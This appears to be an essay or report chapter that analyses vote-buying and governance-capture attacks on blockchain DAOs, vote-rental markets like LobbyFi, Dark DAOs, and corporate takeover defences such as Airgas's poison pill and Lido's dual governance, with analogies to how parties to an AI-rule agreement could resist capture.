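Neutron is a blockchain in the Cosmos family of linked networks. In March 2026, it announced a move to long-term maintenance (ChainCatcher, 2026). It planned to close several services and replace its own governance system with the standard Cosmos one. In September, Astroport and Drop, two applications that ran on Neutron, still held about $9.5 million.

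An attacker took control of both applications with a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment with AI. According to Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, the proposal contained eleven commands that could replace the administrators of the applications' contracts. The applications had multisignature protection, but a vote of Neutron's token holders could override it, so the attacker did not need any of the signers' keys.

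About 11 minutes before voting closed, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN, Neutron's governance token, for $20,199 and staked them to get votes. The attacker had already uploaded code with a function called withdraw_all. After the proposal passed, the attacker installed this code in ten contracts and began to empty them. The active part of the attack took about 24 minutes.

The security firm GoPlus, which Antipov cites, estimated that all the staked tokens protecting Neutron's governance were worth about $113,000. The attacker's purchase cost less than a fifth of that. Either the attacker already had other votes, or the holders of much of the stake didn't vote. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026) adds that the proposal was on an expedited schedule, which left other holders less time to notice it.

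A snapshot of voting power taken at the start of voting would have excluded the tokens bought in the last minutes, but not those that Compound's attackers had spent months collecting.

Neutron's operators paused the network soon after the theft. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that the pause trapped an estimated $5 million. The attacker had moved other assets to the Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain, and its operators halted that chain for about a day. According to the Hub's statement, nobody had exploited the Hub itself and the incident affected only the assets moved from Neutron.

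The operators also moved ATOM, the Hub's currency, from the attacker's address to a multisignature wallet. Antipov puts the amount at 1.23 million ATOM, while White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, puts it at about 1.73 million. The attacker kept about $1.8 million.

That rescue relied on a few operators being able to stop a whole network. According to a recap of a *Cosmos Hub Validator Call*, three entities together have enough voting power to halt the Hub, and the goal is to raise that number to at least seven. Reaching that goal would make sabotage harder but could make an emergency halt slower to arrange.

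A group can gain control of a fading project even without a reported purchase of votes. White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* describes a June vote with very few participants that gave control of the digital-currency project Abracadabra to a new group, which promised to revive it. The next month, wallets controlled by the project moved about $8.3 million of treasury assets without explanation. Only two wallets voted on a later proposal to shut the project down.

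### When buying votes pays

Let *C* be the cost of the votes, *R* the amount the attacker recovers by selling them afterwards, *V* the value the attacker can take by controlling the vote, and *p* the chance of success. On average, an attack makes money if

*C* − *R* < *p* × *V*

At Term Labs, half an ether was worth about $1,200 at the price implied by Crowdfund Insider's figures. If the attacker could not resell the votes, *R* was zero. With *V* at $8.5 million, the attack was then worth trying at any chance of success above about one in 7,000. An attacker with a 1% chance of success would have had an average return of $85,000 per attempt. An attack with a 50% chance of success would have been unprofitable only if the votes had cost at least $4.25 million more than their resale value.

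The calculation leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of arrest, but these would have to be very large to change the result. In the Neutron attack, halting two networks saved most of the money, but the attacker still kept $1.8 million, about 89 times the price of the tokens.

A high price for votes is a weaker defense than it looks, because the buyer still owns the tokens after the vote and can resell them. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that the buyer pays trading fees and loses money if the attack lowers the token's price, though derivatives can sometimes insure against that loss. Borrowing the tokens avoids the price risk but requires a fee and collateral. Flash loans, which were used in the Beanstalk attack, require no collateral, and some markets rent out votes without the tokens.

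An attacker can also sell early. Within about ten hours in November 2023, someone bought tokens of Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing portfolios, submitted a hostile proposal, voted for it and sold the tokens while the vote was still open. If the DAO had locked the tokens until after execution, the attacker would have had to keep them while the price fell, which would have lowered *R*.

Giving every depositor votes automatically would have made Term Labs harder to attack, but perhaps not more expensive. If each deposited dollar had carried equal votes and everyone had voted, an attacker would have needed to deposit slightly more than the $12.45 million in the pool to win a majority. The attacker would have had to raise that money and keep it deposited long enough to win, but would have lost little if they could withdraw it afterwards.

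Feichtinger and colleagues compared the treasuries of 26 DAOs with the value of the tokens whose holders had assigned their votes. The treasury was often worth more, but only rarely after excluding the DAO's own governance tokens, which make up much of many treasuries and would probably lose value in an attack. This suggests few of these DAOs were profitable targets for someone who only wanted the treasury. At Term Labs and Neutron, however, the attackers took money from users' deposits and applications, so a comparison limited to treasuries can greatly understate *V*.

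### The evidence for veto holders

In their review of past attacks, Pahari and colleagues describe ten attempts to acquire votes, five of which failed. They write that in each failed case a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out, and they conclude that DAOs badly need such oversight.

The Indexed Finance case, which Feichtinger and colleagues include among their incidents, fits this conclusion poorly. Ordinary members narrowly voted down the first attacker's proposal. Anyone could have cancelled it once the attacker sold the tokens, but nobody did. A second attacker arrived six days later with more tokens, and members did not have enough votes to stop this attacker's proposal. Their only remaining defense was a proposal they had submitted a day earlier, which would have permanently locked the DAO's assets. Neither side wanted that, so the attacker accepted about $10,000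 to withdraw. The DAO handed control to a multisignature group only afterwards.

Pahari and colleagues also checked the 48 DAOs they studied for the weaknesses that Compound's attackers had used. Only Lido, Frax, Origin and Angle had protection against late voting. Fifteen DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal after it passed. Seven (Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex) had all three weaknesses: anyone could buy votes, late voting was possible and there was no oversight. Uniswap and Ampleforth let a proposer cancel a proposal, but this doesn't protect against an attacker who is also the proposer.

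These seven are not necessarily the easiest DAOs to capture, since the three weaknesses do not include the price of a majority. Pahari and colleagues selected DAOs with large treasuries in May 2024 and left out any that had not held a vote in the previous six months. This helped avoid outdated documents, but it also excluded neglected DAOs, where votes may be cheapest. Some of the 48 may also have changed their rules since then.

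A veto holder lowers the attacker's chance of success. If the veto holder catches a hostile proposal with probability *v*, the attack pays when

*C* − *R* < *p* × (1 − *v*) × *V*

Suppose an attack is certain to succeed unless a veto holder catches it. If the votes cost half of what the attacker could take and have no resale value, a veto holder who catches more than half of all attempts makes the attack unprofitable on average. At Term Labs' prices, the veto holder would have to catch more than 99.98 percent. When votes are almost free, a veto can still stop a particular theft, but it is unlikely to discourage attackers from trying again.

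Pahari and colleagues infer from the theft at Yuan Finance, where the veto holder did not act, that veto holders have to follow every open proposal and recognize the malicious ones in time. This is demanding for people who may go years without needing to cancel anything. Outsiders can also help, as Binance's security team did with the proposal stopped in August 2026, but they have no duty to keep watching.

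Members may welcome a veto that overrules most of the votes cast, as at Venus, if someone has bought the majority, but the same power can block a change that a genuine majority wants. Records of attacks tend to make veto holders look better than they are, because a theft they fail to stop causes a measurable loss, while a reform they wrongly cancel usually does not appear in those records.

On balance, the case for a veto holder is strong when votes are cheap to buy and an approved change could do irreversible harm. Because a veto only blocks changes, misusing it can keep a bad rule in force but cannot introduce a worse one. Limiting the veto to amendments that loosen the rules would further reduce the room for abuse, provided the parties could tell which amendments do that.

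### Approvers who lose interest

Governments and laboratories that approve AI rules would probably not sell their votes on an exchange, so a majority may have no market price. They could still neglect their votes, as Term Labs' depositors did. In the DNA agreement, one laboratory might leave the business and another might stop paying the expert who reads proposed updates. Their votes would remain on the list, but nobody would be managing them.

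The outcome then depends on how the agreement counts votes. Suppose it has nine parties, and an amendment needs a majority of the votes cast, with at least five parties voting. When all nine vote, it takes five of them to loosen the risk bound. If four lose interest and stop voting, three of the remaining five can loosen it. Those three now have a power that the parties meant to give only to five, even though nobody has bought a vote or changed the procedure.

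The parties could instead require five approvals regardless of how many vote. If four parties were absent, amendments would then be harder to pass because the other five would all have to agree. The Cosmos Hub has a similar problem, since its proposals need 40 percent turnout, which is harder to reach when operators do not vote. Under such a rule, the active parties would be tempted to lower the threshold or remove the absent members, and either change would make a later capture easier.

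A better response might be to reduce what a vote can do as participation falls. When Neutron moved to maintenance, it closed services, but a vote could still replace the administrators of contracts holding millions of dollars. The nine parties could agree, for example, that loosening a restriction requires at least seven of them to vote, while a smaller number can add one. But any three parties could then block a loosening by staying away, even one that vaccine makers urgently need.

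Even with full turnout, parties may approve updates without reading them. A ministry that signs every update unread is more useful to someone trying to weaken the rules than a party that has stopped attending. The agreement could require each party that approves a looser rule to submit a written technical assessment, but a ministry that has lost interest could have an AI model write the assessment and sign that unread too.

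## LobbyFi, Curve and markets that rent out votes

Compound's attackers acquired tokens to get the votes attached to them, but someone who wants only the votes can often rent them. Many DAOs let token holders keep their tokens while delegating their votes to another address, which the token contract records. Holders can therefore rent out their votes by delegating them to a paying customer or to a service that sells them to customers.

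Feichtinger and colleagues describe Paladin Lending, which automated this. Holders deposited tokens in a pool, and a customer paid a fee to use some of the votes. The pool moved the tokens into a separate contract, which delegated their votes to the customer until the fee ran out. The customer had no access to the tokens and needed no collateral.

Many votes are available to rent because most holders do not use theirs. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* reports that holders voted with an average of 3.7 percent of circulating tokens at Aave, 6.4 percent at Uniswap and 11.2 percent at Compound.

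### Payments to Curve voters

Curve, the exchange whose pool tokens Beanstalk's attacker used, gives newly issued tokens to people who deposit money in its trading pools. People who lock up Curve's token vote on how much each pool gets, and a longer lock gives them more votes. A project that wants more deposits in its pool can pay voters to send rewards there. Many people vote through Convex, a service that combines locked Curve tokens, and Votium passes the projects' payments on to Convex's voters.

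Hidden Hand, a similar marketplace that serves Balancer and other projects, has handled more than $35 million in such payments, according to Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. A project can offer a fixed amount per vote or cap its total spending. Voters can let Hidden Hand vote for them wherever the pay is highest, for a fee of 4 percent of their rewards.

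These votes only divide up a stream of new tokens, so whoever captures them can waste the rewards but cannot change how the exchange works. A Balancer user known as Humpy gained 35 percent of the locked votes and directed about $1.8 million in new tokens to a pool that Humpy had created, which earned Balancer only $17,000 in the same period. Locking is supposed to make voters care about a project's long-term value, but Humpy could collect most of the rewards while sharing their cost with every other holder.

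### How LobbyFi sells votes

LobbyFi extended the trade to ordinary proposals, including those of Arbitrum's DAO. Holders delegate their votes to it, and it offers the whole bloc for sale on each proposal. A buyer can pay a fixed price in ether to choose how the bloc votes, or buyers can bid for different outcomes, and the bloc votes for the one with the largest total. If the bids do not reach a minimum, the bloc abstains, which still counts toward the quorum. LobbyFi's team sets the prices and decides which proposals to list. It can refuse to sell votes on a proposal it considers harmful and cast the bloc against that proposal.

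Early in 2025, a single wallet delegated about 18 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, to LobbyFi, raising its share of the votes from about 1 percent to 10 percent. Over the next two months, LobbyFi's fixed prices for the bloc ranged from 0.45 to 18.85 ether, always less than half a percent of the tokens' market value. When a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges 1 percent of the expected gain, regardless of how much the proposal might harm everyone else.

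Few people bought votes. Colebrander and Nave found that fixed-price sales brought in 5.2 ether in the first quarter of 2025, whereas selling the voting bloc on every proposal would have brought in 81. Delegators earned a return of about 0.2 percent for the quarter.

Colebrander and Nave doubt that rented votes alone could capture Arbitrum. An attacker would need about 200 million votes to be confident of overcoming opposition. LobbyFi, a similar service called Event Horizon and the lending markets could together supply about 75 million. Elections with several candidates are easier targets, because a bloc only needs enough votes to lift a runner-up past the lowest-placed winner.

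### The committee election of 2025

In March 2025, Arbitrum's DAO began an election for three seats on a committee that would oversee OpCo, a new organization created to carry out the DAO's strategy. Twelve candidates ran, and encryption hid the votes until the election ended on 3 April.

LobbyFi estimated in *OpCo*, a forum post about the sale, that a seat was worth about 66 ether in pay and bonus. It considered the election safe to list because the Arbitrum Foundation had already screened the candidates. It offered the whole bloc of votes, for one candidate only, at a fixed price of 5 ether.

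A user called hitmonlee.eth paid about $10,000 for 19.3 million votes, as CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports. The tokens behind the votes were worth more than $6.5 million. The buyer supported Joseph Schiarizzi, who disclosed the purchase himself and said he had not asked for the votes.

blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) says the purchase helped secure him a seat, but he lost. The final tally in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* puts Schiarizzi fourth with 26.3 million votes, 14.4 million behind the last winner. Without the rented votes, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth.

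That margin may overstate how safe the election was. A participant in the later forum debate, *DAO Discussion*, said delegates had responded to the sale by voting strategically for other candidates. If the buyer had rented the votes secretly, the winners might have received fewer votes.

### Why Arbitrum did not ban vote buying

The Arbitrum Foundation started that debate after the election. Lampros DAO, a governance team, warned in *DAO Discussion* that people would lose trust in the Arbitrum DAO if positions seemed to be for sale. Lampros still opposed a ban, because LobbyFi's openness had let members see who was buying votes and for whom. Others expected a ban to drive the trade into private channels.

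One participant objected that renting was the only way to gain votes while voting was under way. A vote snapshot does not prevent such rentals, because it already includes LobbyFi's bloc and a sale only changes who directs that bloc.

Another team suggested limiting how many votes any voter could give one candidate. A limit of 10 million would have forced LobbyFi to give the rest of its votes to other candidates, though it might have avoided the limit by spreading its delegations over several addresses. Other participants wanted to reward holders who voted or locked up their tokens. Delegators earned so little from LobbyFi that the DAO might have outbid it with a modest reward, but the DAO would also have had to pay people who would never have rented out their votes.

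Arbitrum DAO did not ban vote buying, and later in 2025 it dropped a rule that vote buying had made unenforceable. Under the old rule, candidates for the OpCo committee could give themselves at most a third of their own votes, and no more than they gave any other candidate. Entropy, a firm that drafts many of Arbitrum's procedures, pointed out in *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* that a candidate could send money to a new address and buy votes from there. This put candidates who obeyed the rule at a disadvantage. Entropy also reported a strong consensus that if the DAO tried to cancel purchased votes, buyers would keep finding ways around it and the DAO would fail to stop them. The DAO approved the change, which let candidates give themselves all their votes.

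Later that year, the security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes in an election for Arbitrum's emergency body, the Security Council. In *Governance Security*, blockful called the purchase a stress test and said it would resign if it won. A commenter put the price of the votes at 1.4 ether. blockful lost. Entropy said delegates had needed to use votes they were holding in reserve to push blockful out of the top six, and condemned the test for putting Arbitrum's credibility at risk. blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, then worth $8.5 million, so a buyer could get a large part of the necessary votes from LobbyFi for very little money.

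AGV, Arbitrum's gaming fund, proposed a safeguard for its council election in late 2025. Any candidate who would have lost without purchased votes would face a second vote to confirm the result. The safeguard depends on knowing which votes someone bought, and a buyer could rent votes for the confirmation too.

### Why renting can be worse than buying

Unlike a buyer, a renter does not lose money when the token's price falls. If the 19.3 million ARB behind the committee votes had lost a fifth of their value, a buyer would have lost about $1.3 million. If the votes were rented, the delegators would have borne that loss, and the renter would have paid only the $10,000 fee.

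An attacker might also bribe delegates, who often control many more votes than they own. Delegates too would lose little from the fall in price, though Feichtinger and colleagues note that many are publicly known and would risk their reputations and perhaps prosecution.

Owners still bear the loss, but small holders might not charge for it, because each has little influence on the result and refusing to sell their votes does little to protect them. Feichtinger and colleagues credit this argument to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

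Suppose a thousand voters have one vote each, and a proposal needs 501 votes. If it passes, each voter loses $1,000. Each thinks there is a 1 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. Selling the vote then adds an expected loss of

0.01 × $1,000 = $10

A voter who cares only about money should accept anything above $10. An attacker can buy 501 votes for about $5,000 and impose a loss of $1 million.

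The 1 percent figure is fairly generous to the defenders. If each of the other 999 voters voted by tossing a fair coin, a voter's chance of being decisive would be about 2.5 percent, and a vote would cost $25. A voter who considered every possible tally equally likely would put the chance at 0.1 percent and sell for just over $1. If each of the others independently had a 60 percent chance of voting against, the chance of being decisive would be below one in a billion.

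But if the attacker bought exactly 501 votes and everyone else voted against the proposal, each seller's vote would be decisive, and sellers who foresaw this would want more than $1,000. The attacker could avoid this problem by buying 600 votes for about $6,000, so that no single seller could change the result.

An attacker with more money can promise each voter $1,001 if that vote proves decisive and $1 otherwise. Accepting then leaves a voter a dollar better off whatever the others do. If all thousand accept, nobody's vote is decisive and the attacker pays only $1,000. But voters have to believe the promise. With exactly 501 acceptances, the attacker would owe more than $500,000, so a contract might have to hold that sum until the vote ends.

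The assumption that voters are selfish matters more. A voter who gives other people's losses a tenth of the weight of their own would want about $1,000 to sell their vote, even if it had only a 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome. Voters may also refuse bribes on principle. The assumption of equal votes is unrealistic for most DAOs, where an attacker would have to deal with large holders, who have more to lose and are more likely to be decisive. Voters together stand to lose $1 million, so they could jointly outbid the attacker, but each would prefer that the others pay.

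LobbyFi's low prices fit this argument but do not confirm it. Its delegators may simply have expected little harm from the proposals it listed.

### Dark DAOs

LobbyFi's sales are public, so other voters can respond. By contrast, the Dark DAO, which Philip Daian and colleagues described in 2018, is a vote-buying scheme that outsiders cannot detect. It can use trusted hardware, a processor that prevents even the machine's owner from reading or altering the secrets of the program it runs. The processor can also provide attestation, signed evidence of which program it is running.

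A sale could work as follows:

1. The seller's voting key is created inside the trusted hardware, and the seller never sees it.
2. The program lets the seller use the account normally, but casts its votes as the buyer directs.
3. The buyer checks the attestation and puts the payment under the program's control.
4. The program casts the vote and releases the payment.

On the blockchain, the votes seem to come from unrelated people. The buyer and seller do not have to trust or even know each other, because the program carries out the exchange.

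A secret ballot normally discourages bribery because sellers cannot prove how they voted, so they can take the money and vote as they like. With a Dark DAO, the program casts the vote, so the buyer needs no proof from the seller. Arbitrum's committee election had a simpler version of this problem. Ballots were secret during voting, but a buyer still paid for the bloc because LobbyFi cast the votes. The buyer had to trust LobbyFi, though trusted hardware could remove that need.

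Encrypting votes until voting closed did not stop late voting at Arbitrum. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* reports that 52 percent of voting power in encrypted elections was cast in the last day, compared with 42 percent in public ones. In 2026, Entropy proposed letting organizers choose whether to use encryption.

Austgen and co-authors later built working Dark DAO prototypes on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose contracts run in trusted hardware. Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a Dark DAO at Arbitrum, and Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none operating anywhere in 2024. But Dark DAOs are designed to leave no sign, so this is weak evidence that none exist.

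Austgen and co-authors also proposed voting-bloc entropy, which groups voters by how they behave. Colebrander and Nave applied a version of it to 69 Arbitrum proposals. Their score is −log₂ *s*, where *s* is the largest bloc's share of the votes, so a lower score means more concentrated power. When they grouped wallets that voted alike at least 80 percent of the time, the largest bloc had 895 wallets and 8.5 percent of the delegated votes, for a score of 3.55. At 90 percent similarity, the largest bloc held 2.1 percent and the score was 5.60. The measure can reveal people who regularly vote together, whether or not anyone pays them, but it would miss a Dark DAO whose members voted independently until they coordinated on one important proposal.

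### Countermeasures and their limits

Some secret voting systems let voters privately replace their keys, so a bribed voter can give the briber a vote cast with an old key, which the count ignores. This defense fails if trusted hardware has controlled the account from the start, because the program running on the hardware can refuse to replace the key. Such systems may also rely on an operator who can see the votes and could sell that information.

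Cryptographers have therefore proposed requiring voters to prove that they know their own keys and can use them without restriction. Such a voter can always cast a different vote, so a program can no longer guarantee the sale. But the proof may need special hardware, and organizations that deliberately split a key among several people would have trouble providing it. The requirement also wouldn't prevent sales in which the seller voluntarily votes as agreed.

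Locking tokens until some time after a vote makes owners bear more of the consequences, but not those who rent votes, and a small holder still has little reason to refuse a bribe. A veto holder may be more useful against hidden bribery, because they can judge the proposal without knowing why anyone voted for it. The attacker might then try to bribe the veto holder, but a few named people with reputations to lose should cost more to bribe than a crowd of small holders.

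### The case for vote markets

Defenders of vote markets argue that payment gets idle votes used. Event Horizon pays holders about 15 percent a year to delegate their votes to a bloc directed by people who take part. The money comes from incentives provided by Optimism, another blockchain project. Such payments may raise turnout without improving decisions, since holders can collect them without reading anything.

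The stronger argument is that public prices let members see how little an attack would cost and respond to a particular purchase, as Arbitrum's delegates did. This benefit lasts only as long as buyers use the public market. LobbyFi's team would turn away an attacker with a plainly harmful proposal, who would then have good reason to buy votes privately.

Defenders also point out that a bribe can serve a good cause. In April 2022, a thief took $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO. Its members voted to compensate the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax, had lost about $21 million between them. They publicly offered Tribe's token holders about 10 cents per token, or more than $9 million, to support repayment. In September, the members voted to repay everyone. Olympus and Frax acted in their own interest, but their payments also helped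 the other victims and led Tribe DAO to keep its original promise.

Colebrander and Nave suggest that vote buying might also have helped Aave in June 2023. Curve's founder had borrowed heavily against Curve's token, and experts advised Aave's members to stop accepting more of it from him as collateral. The members rejected this advice, then accepted it two months later, after a crisis had nearly caused large losses. An outsider could have bought votes for the experts' side in June, but the founder would have had at least as strong a motive to buy votes against it.

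### Side payments among parties to an AI agreement

A ban on every payment for votes would also rule out much ordinary bargaining. Suppose a health ministry will support a stricter bound in the DNA agreement only if the richer parties pay for its new screening laboratory. Most people would call that a fair contribution. If a company offers the ministry the same laboratory in return for supporting a looser bound, the offer looks like a bribe, although both exchanges trade a laboratory for a vote.

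Vote buying can pass a harmful change when not everyone harmed has to agree to it. Suppose five parties govern the bound, and loosening it would bring party A $250 million but cost each of the others $100 million, a net loss of $150 million. If all five must consent, A would have to pay the others at least $400 million, more than it would gain, so the change fails. If three votes are enough, A can pay two parties slightly more than $100 million each and keep nearly $50 million, while the two unpaid parties lose $200 million between them.

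A may not have to pay that much. Each of the other four may fear that it will bear the loss and get no payment if two of the rest sell first. Like the small token holders, it might then accept far less than it will lose from the change.

Unanimous consent prevents this but gives each party a veto, which it can use to demand payment for a change that everyone needs. The parties could require unanimity only for loosening the rules, or require that any payment offered for a looser rule go to all of them on equal terms. Neither requirement protects people outside the agreement, who have no vote and would bear much of the harm from an engineered pathogen.

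The agreement could also require the parties to disclose, before a vote, any payment connected with the amendment. States and large laboratories are easier to watch than anonymous wallets, but they exchange so many favors that it would often be unclear which ones were connected with an amendment. Secret deals could also become easier to enforce. Aarne and Petrie suggested keeping approvers' keys inside hardware that will not sign conflicting rules for AI chips. If an approver could choose what else that hardware ran, it could program the same device to sign as a buyer directed.

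## Airgas, Lido and defences against takeover

Companies faced buyers of voting power long before DAOs did. Most shares carry votes, and anyone who buys enough of them can replace the directors. The usual defences slow the buyer down, much as a timelock does. But someone must be able to lift them, and in a company this power often belongs to the directors the buyer wants to replace.

### The bid for Airgas

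Air Products and Airgas both sold industrial gases. In October 2009, Air Products privately offered $60 a share for Airgas (Chandler, 2011, *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*). Airgas's directors refused, and in February 2010 Air Products made a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from their owners. By December it had raised its price to $70 in cash, but the directors thought Airgas was worth at least $78.

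A poison pill stopped Air Products from buying the shares directly. Under such a plan, if anyone acquires a set fraction of a company (15 percent at Airgas) without the directors' approval, every other shareholder may buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $60 each, and a bidder acquires 15. If the other shareholders buy one new share at $30 for each of the 85 they hold, the company then has 185 shares worth about $46 each. The bidder's stake shrinks to 8 percent and loses nearly a quarter of its value. Bidders therefore stay below the threshold and try to get the pill removed, which the directors can do at any time.

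If the directors refuse, a bidder can ask shareholders to elect new ones. Airgas had a staggered board, with nine directors in three groups and one group up for election each year. A bidder therefore needed two annual meetings to win a majority. In September 2010 Air Products' candidates won all three available seats, including the one held by Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive. Eight days later the board created a tenth seat and gave it to McCausland.

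An ordinary majority of shareholders also voted to bring the next annual meeting forward to January 2011. Delaware's Supreme Court struck down the change because it cut short the terms of directors, whom the charter allowed shareholders to remove only with a 67 percent vote.

Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, a guide for law students, describes the two options Air Products had left. It could wait eight months for the next annual meeting, or call a special meeting and remove the whole board with 67 percent of the votes. The directors owned about 11 percent of the shares, so if they all voted against removal, Air Products would need about three-quarters of the rest.

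The three candidates Air Products got elected to the Airgas board agreed, once they had joined, that $70 a share was too low, and one of them said, "We have to protect the pill." This counts against the view that Airgas's directors were only protecting their jobs.

### Why the court let the pill stay

Air Products asked the court to make Airgas remove the pill. Under Delaware law, directors who block a bid must show that they investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to see a threat, and that their response was proportionate. Airgas's directors had taken advice from three outside financial firms. The threat they identified was that the price was too low and most shareholders would probably accept it anyway, either because they didn't believe the directors or because they wanted a quick profit.

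Chandler, the judge, found this hard to accept as a threat, because the shareholders were sophisticated and had had more than a year to hear the directors' case. Chandler personally thought the pill had served its legitimate purpose. But higher courts had already recognized an inadequate price as a threat, so Chandler ruled for Airgas on 15 February 2011, sixteen months after the first approach, and Air Products withdrew.

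Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) left open whether the Delaware Supreme Court would adopt Chandler's doubts. Arnold & Porter's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Airgas Pill* (2011) advised that shareholders who might want to accept a bid should eliminate a staggered board long before a bidder appears.

A delay that gives voters time to learn the facts can end on a fixed date, but at Airgas the directors, who were a party to the dispute, chose when it ended. In an AI agreement, a secretariat that could suspend any amendment "until members are properly informed" could likewise delay any change it disliked for as long as it chose.

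### Supermajorities and unequal votes

Airgas had two further defenses. A Delaware statute restricted mergers with a large shareholder for three years. The company's charter required 67 percent of all votes for a merger with anyone who held 20 percent or more, unless a majority of the disinterested directors approved it or the deal met certain conditions on price and procedure. Such a clause protects small shareholders from a buyer who gets control and then forces them out at a low price. It also makes the directors' approval more valuable to a bidder, because it removes the 67 percent requirement.

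Some companies issue shares with unequal votes, so that founders can sell most of the company and still control it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies newly listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

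| Defense | What it delays | Whom it protects | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | Buying a large stake, for as long as the directors keep the pill | Shareholders who might sell too cheaply; directors | The directors |
| Staggered board | Replacing most directors, until a second annual meeting | Directors and people who rely on their plans | Directors and shareholders together, by amending the charter |
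| Supermajority clause | A merger, until enough votes support it | Small shareholders | At Airgas, the disinterested directors, for a particular merger |
| Unequal votes | Any change the favored holders oppose, often indefinitely | Founders and others with extra votes | Those holders, unless the extra votes expire |

The directors or founders have some control over each of these defenses. Ordinary shareholders can't lift any of them alone, except by voting out the directors, which the defenses make harder.

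### Long-term value or entrenchment

Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied 92 hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. They found that an effective staggered board, meaning one that a bidder could not easily get around, raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent. Such a board cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34 to 14 percent, and the chance of a sale to another buyer from 32 to 25 percent. No bidder in the sample defeated an effective staggered board through elections.

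Shareholders whose companies stayed independent did considerably worse than those whose companies accepted a bid, and staggered boards did not raise the price of completed deals enough to make up for this. Bebchuk and co-authors estimated the overall loss to target shareholders at 8 to 10 percent.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*. They studied how companies' value changed when the companies adopted or dropped a staggered board between 1978 and 2015, and found no evidence that staggered boards lowered value. Among companies that did a lot of research, or that depended heavily on relationships with employees, customers or suppliers, staggered boards were associated with higher value. Their explanation is that a staggered board helps a company commit to long-term plans. For example, a supplier is more willing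 to build a factory for one customer if no buyer can take over that customer next month and cancel the plan.

Both findings could be true. Bebchuk and co-authors studied only companies that had already received a hostile bid, when refusing it has an obvious downside. Any benefit from commitment would come before any bid, and would also appear in companies that never received one. Cremers and co-authors could measure that benefit, but companies choose when to change their boards, and the more promising ones may have chosen to keep their defences.

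The same difficulty affects Ritter's figures on unequal votes. Technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind, but founders of exceptional companies may be able to demand more votes.

Shareholders who kept their Airgas stock did well. In November 2015 the company agreed to sell itself to Air Liquide, another gas company, for $143 a share, about twice Air Products' last offer. One success is little evidence about defenses in general, and markets rose a good deal in those years, but the directors' estimate of $78 does not look like a pretext.

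For an AI agreement, the most relevant result is probably the least disputed one, that these defenses make incumbents much more likely to stay in charge. Whether that is good depends on who they are and what they do with the extra time, and share prices can't measure that for a safety rule. The commitment argument does carry over, because a laboratory is more likely to pay for expensive screening if it expects the rule to survive the next change of government. The worry about entrenchment also carries over, because the same protection would preserve a rule that the founding parties wrote to suit themselves.

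### Lido's dual governance

At Lido, the depositors can trigger the delay, though they are neither the voters nor the managers. Lido takes deposits of ether and stakes them, which means locking them up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. Depositors receive stETH, a token that represents their claim. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on the program that controls the deposits. Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance* describes this as a principal-agent problem, since one group makes decisions about another group's money.

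In mid-2025 LDO holders voted on a remedy called dual governance, in a ballot that Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* dates to 30 June. Depositors still can't propose or pass anything. They can object by locking stETH in an escrow contract whose code nobody can change. According to Lido's *Dual Governance* and its user documentation, a decision then goes through these stages:

1. If no one objects, an approved decision waits three days before anyone can execute it.
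2. Once the escrow holds 1 percent of all stETH, execution stops for at least 5 days. The delay grows with the amount locked, up to 45 days.
3. At 10 percent, a "rage quit" begins. No decision can take effect until everyone in the escrow has withdrawn their ether.

Lido's *LIP-28*, the proposal that set these terms, has the delay grow in proportion to the amount locked. If it grows in a straight line between the thresholds, locking *x* percent of stETH gives a delay in days of

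5 + 40 × (*x* − 1) / 9

With 5.5 percent locked, for example, the delay would be 25 days. During that time the LDO holders can cancel the decision, or the objectors can change their minds and take their tokens back.

The third stage deals with a weakness of ordinary exit windows. Ethereum processes staking withdrawals through a single queue with limited capacity, so a large group may need weeks or months to get out. A fixed delay of three days would protect only the people at the front of the queue. If depositors want to withdraw an amount *D* and the queue handles *r* per day, the delay has to last at least *D*/*r* days to protect them all. Lido doesn't have to estimate the delay in advance, because the freeze lasts until the withdrawals are finished.

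This arrangement reverses the position at Airgas, where shareholders wanted to accept an offer and the directors controlled the defense. At Lido, depositors control the defense, and the incumbent LDO holders can't switch it off while the objection lasts. A buyer of LDO tokens would face the same obstacle. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes a hypothetical takeover in which a large LDO holder proposes a change that endangers deposits, and depositors delay the change and leave.

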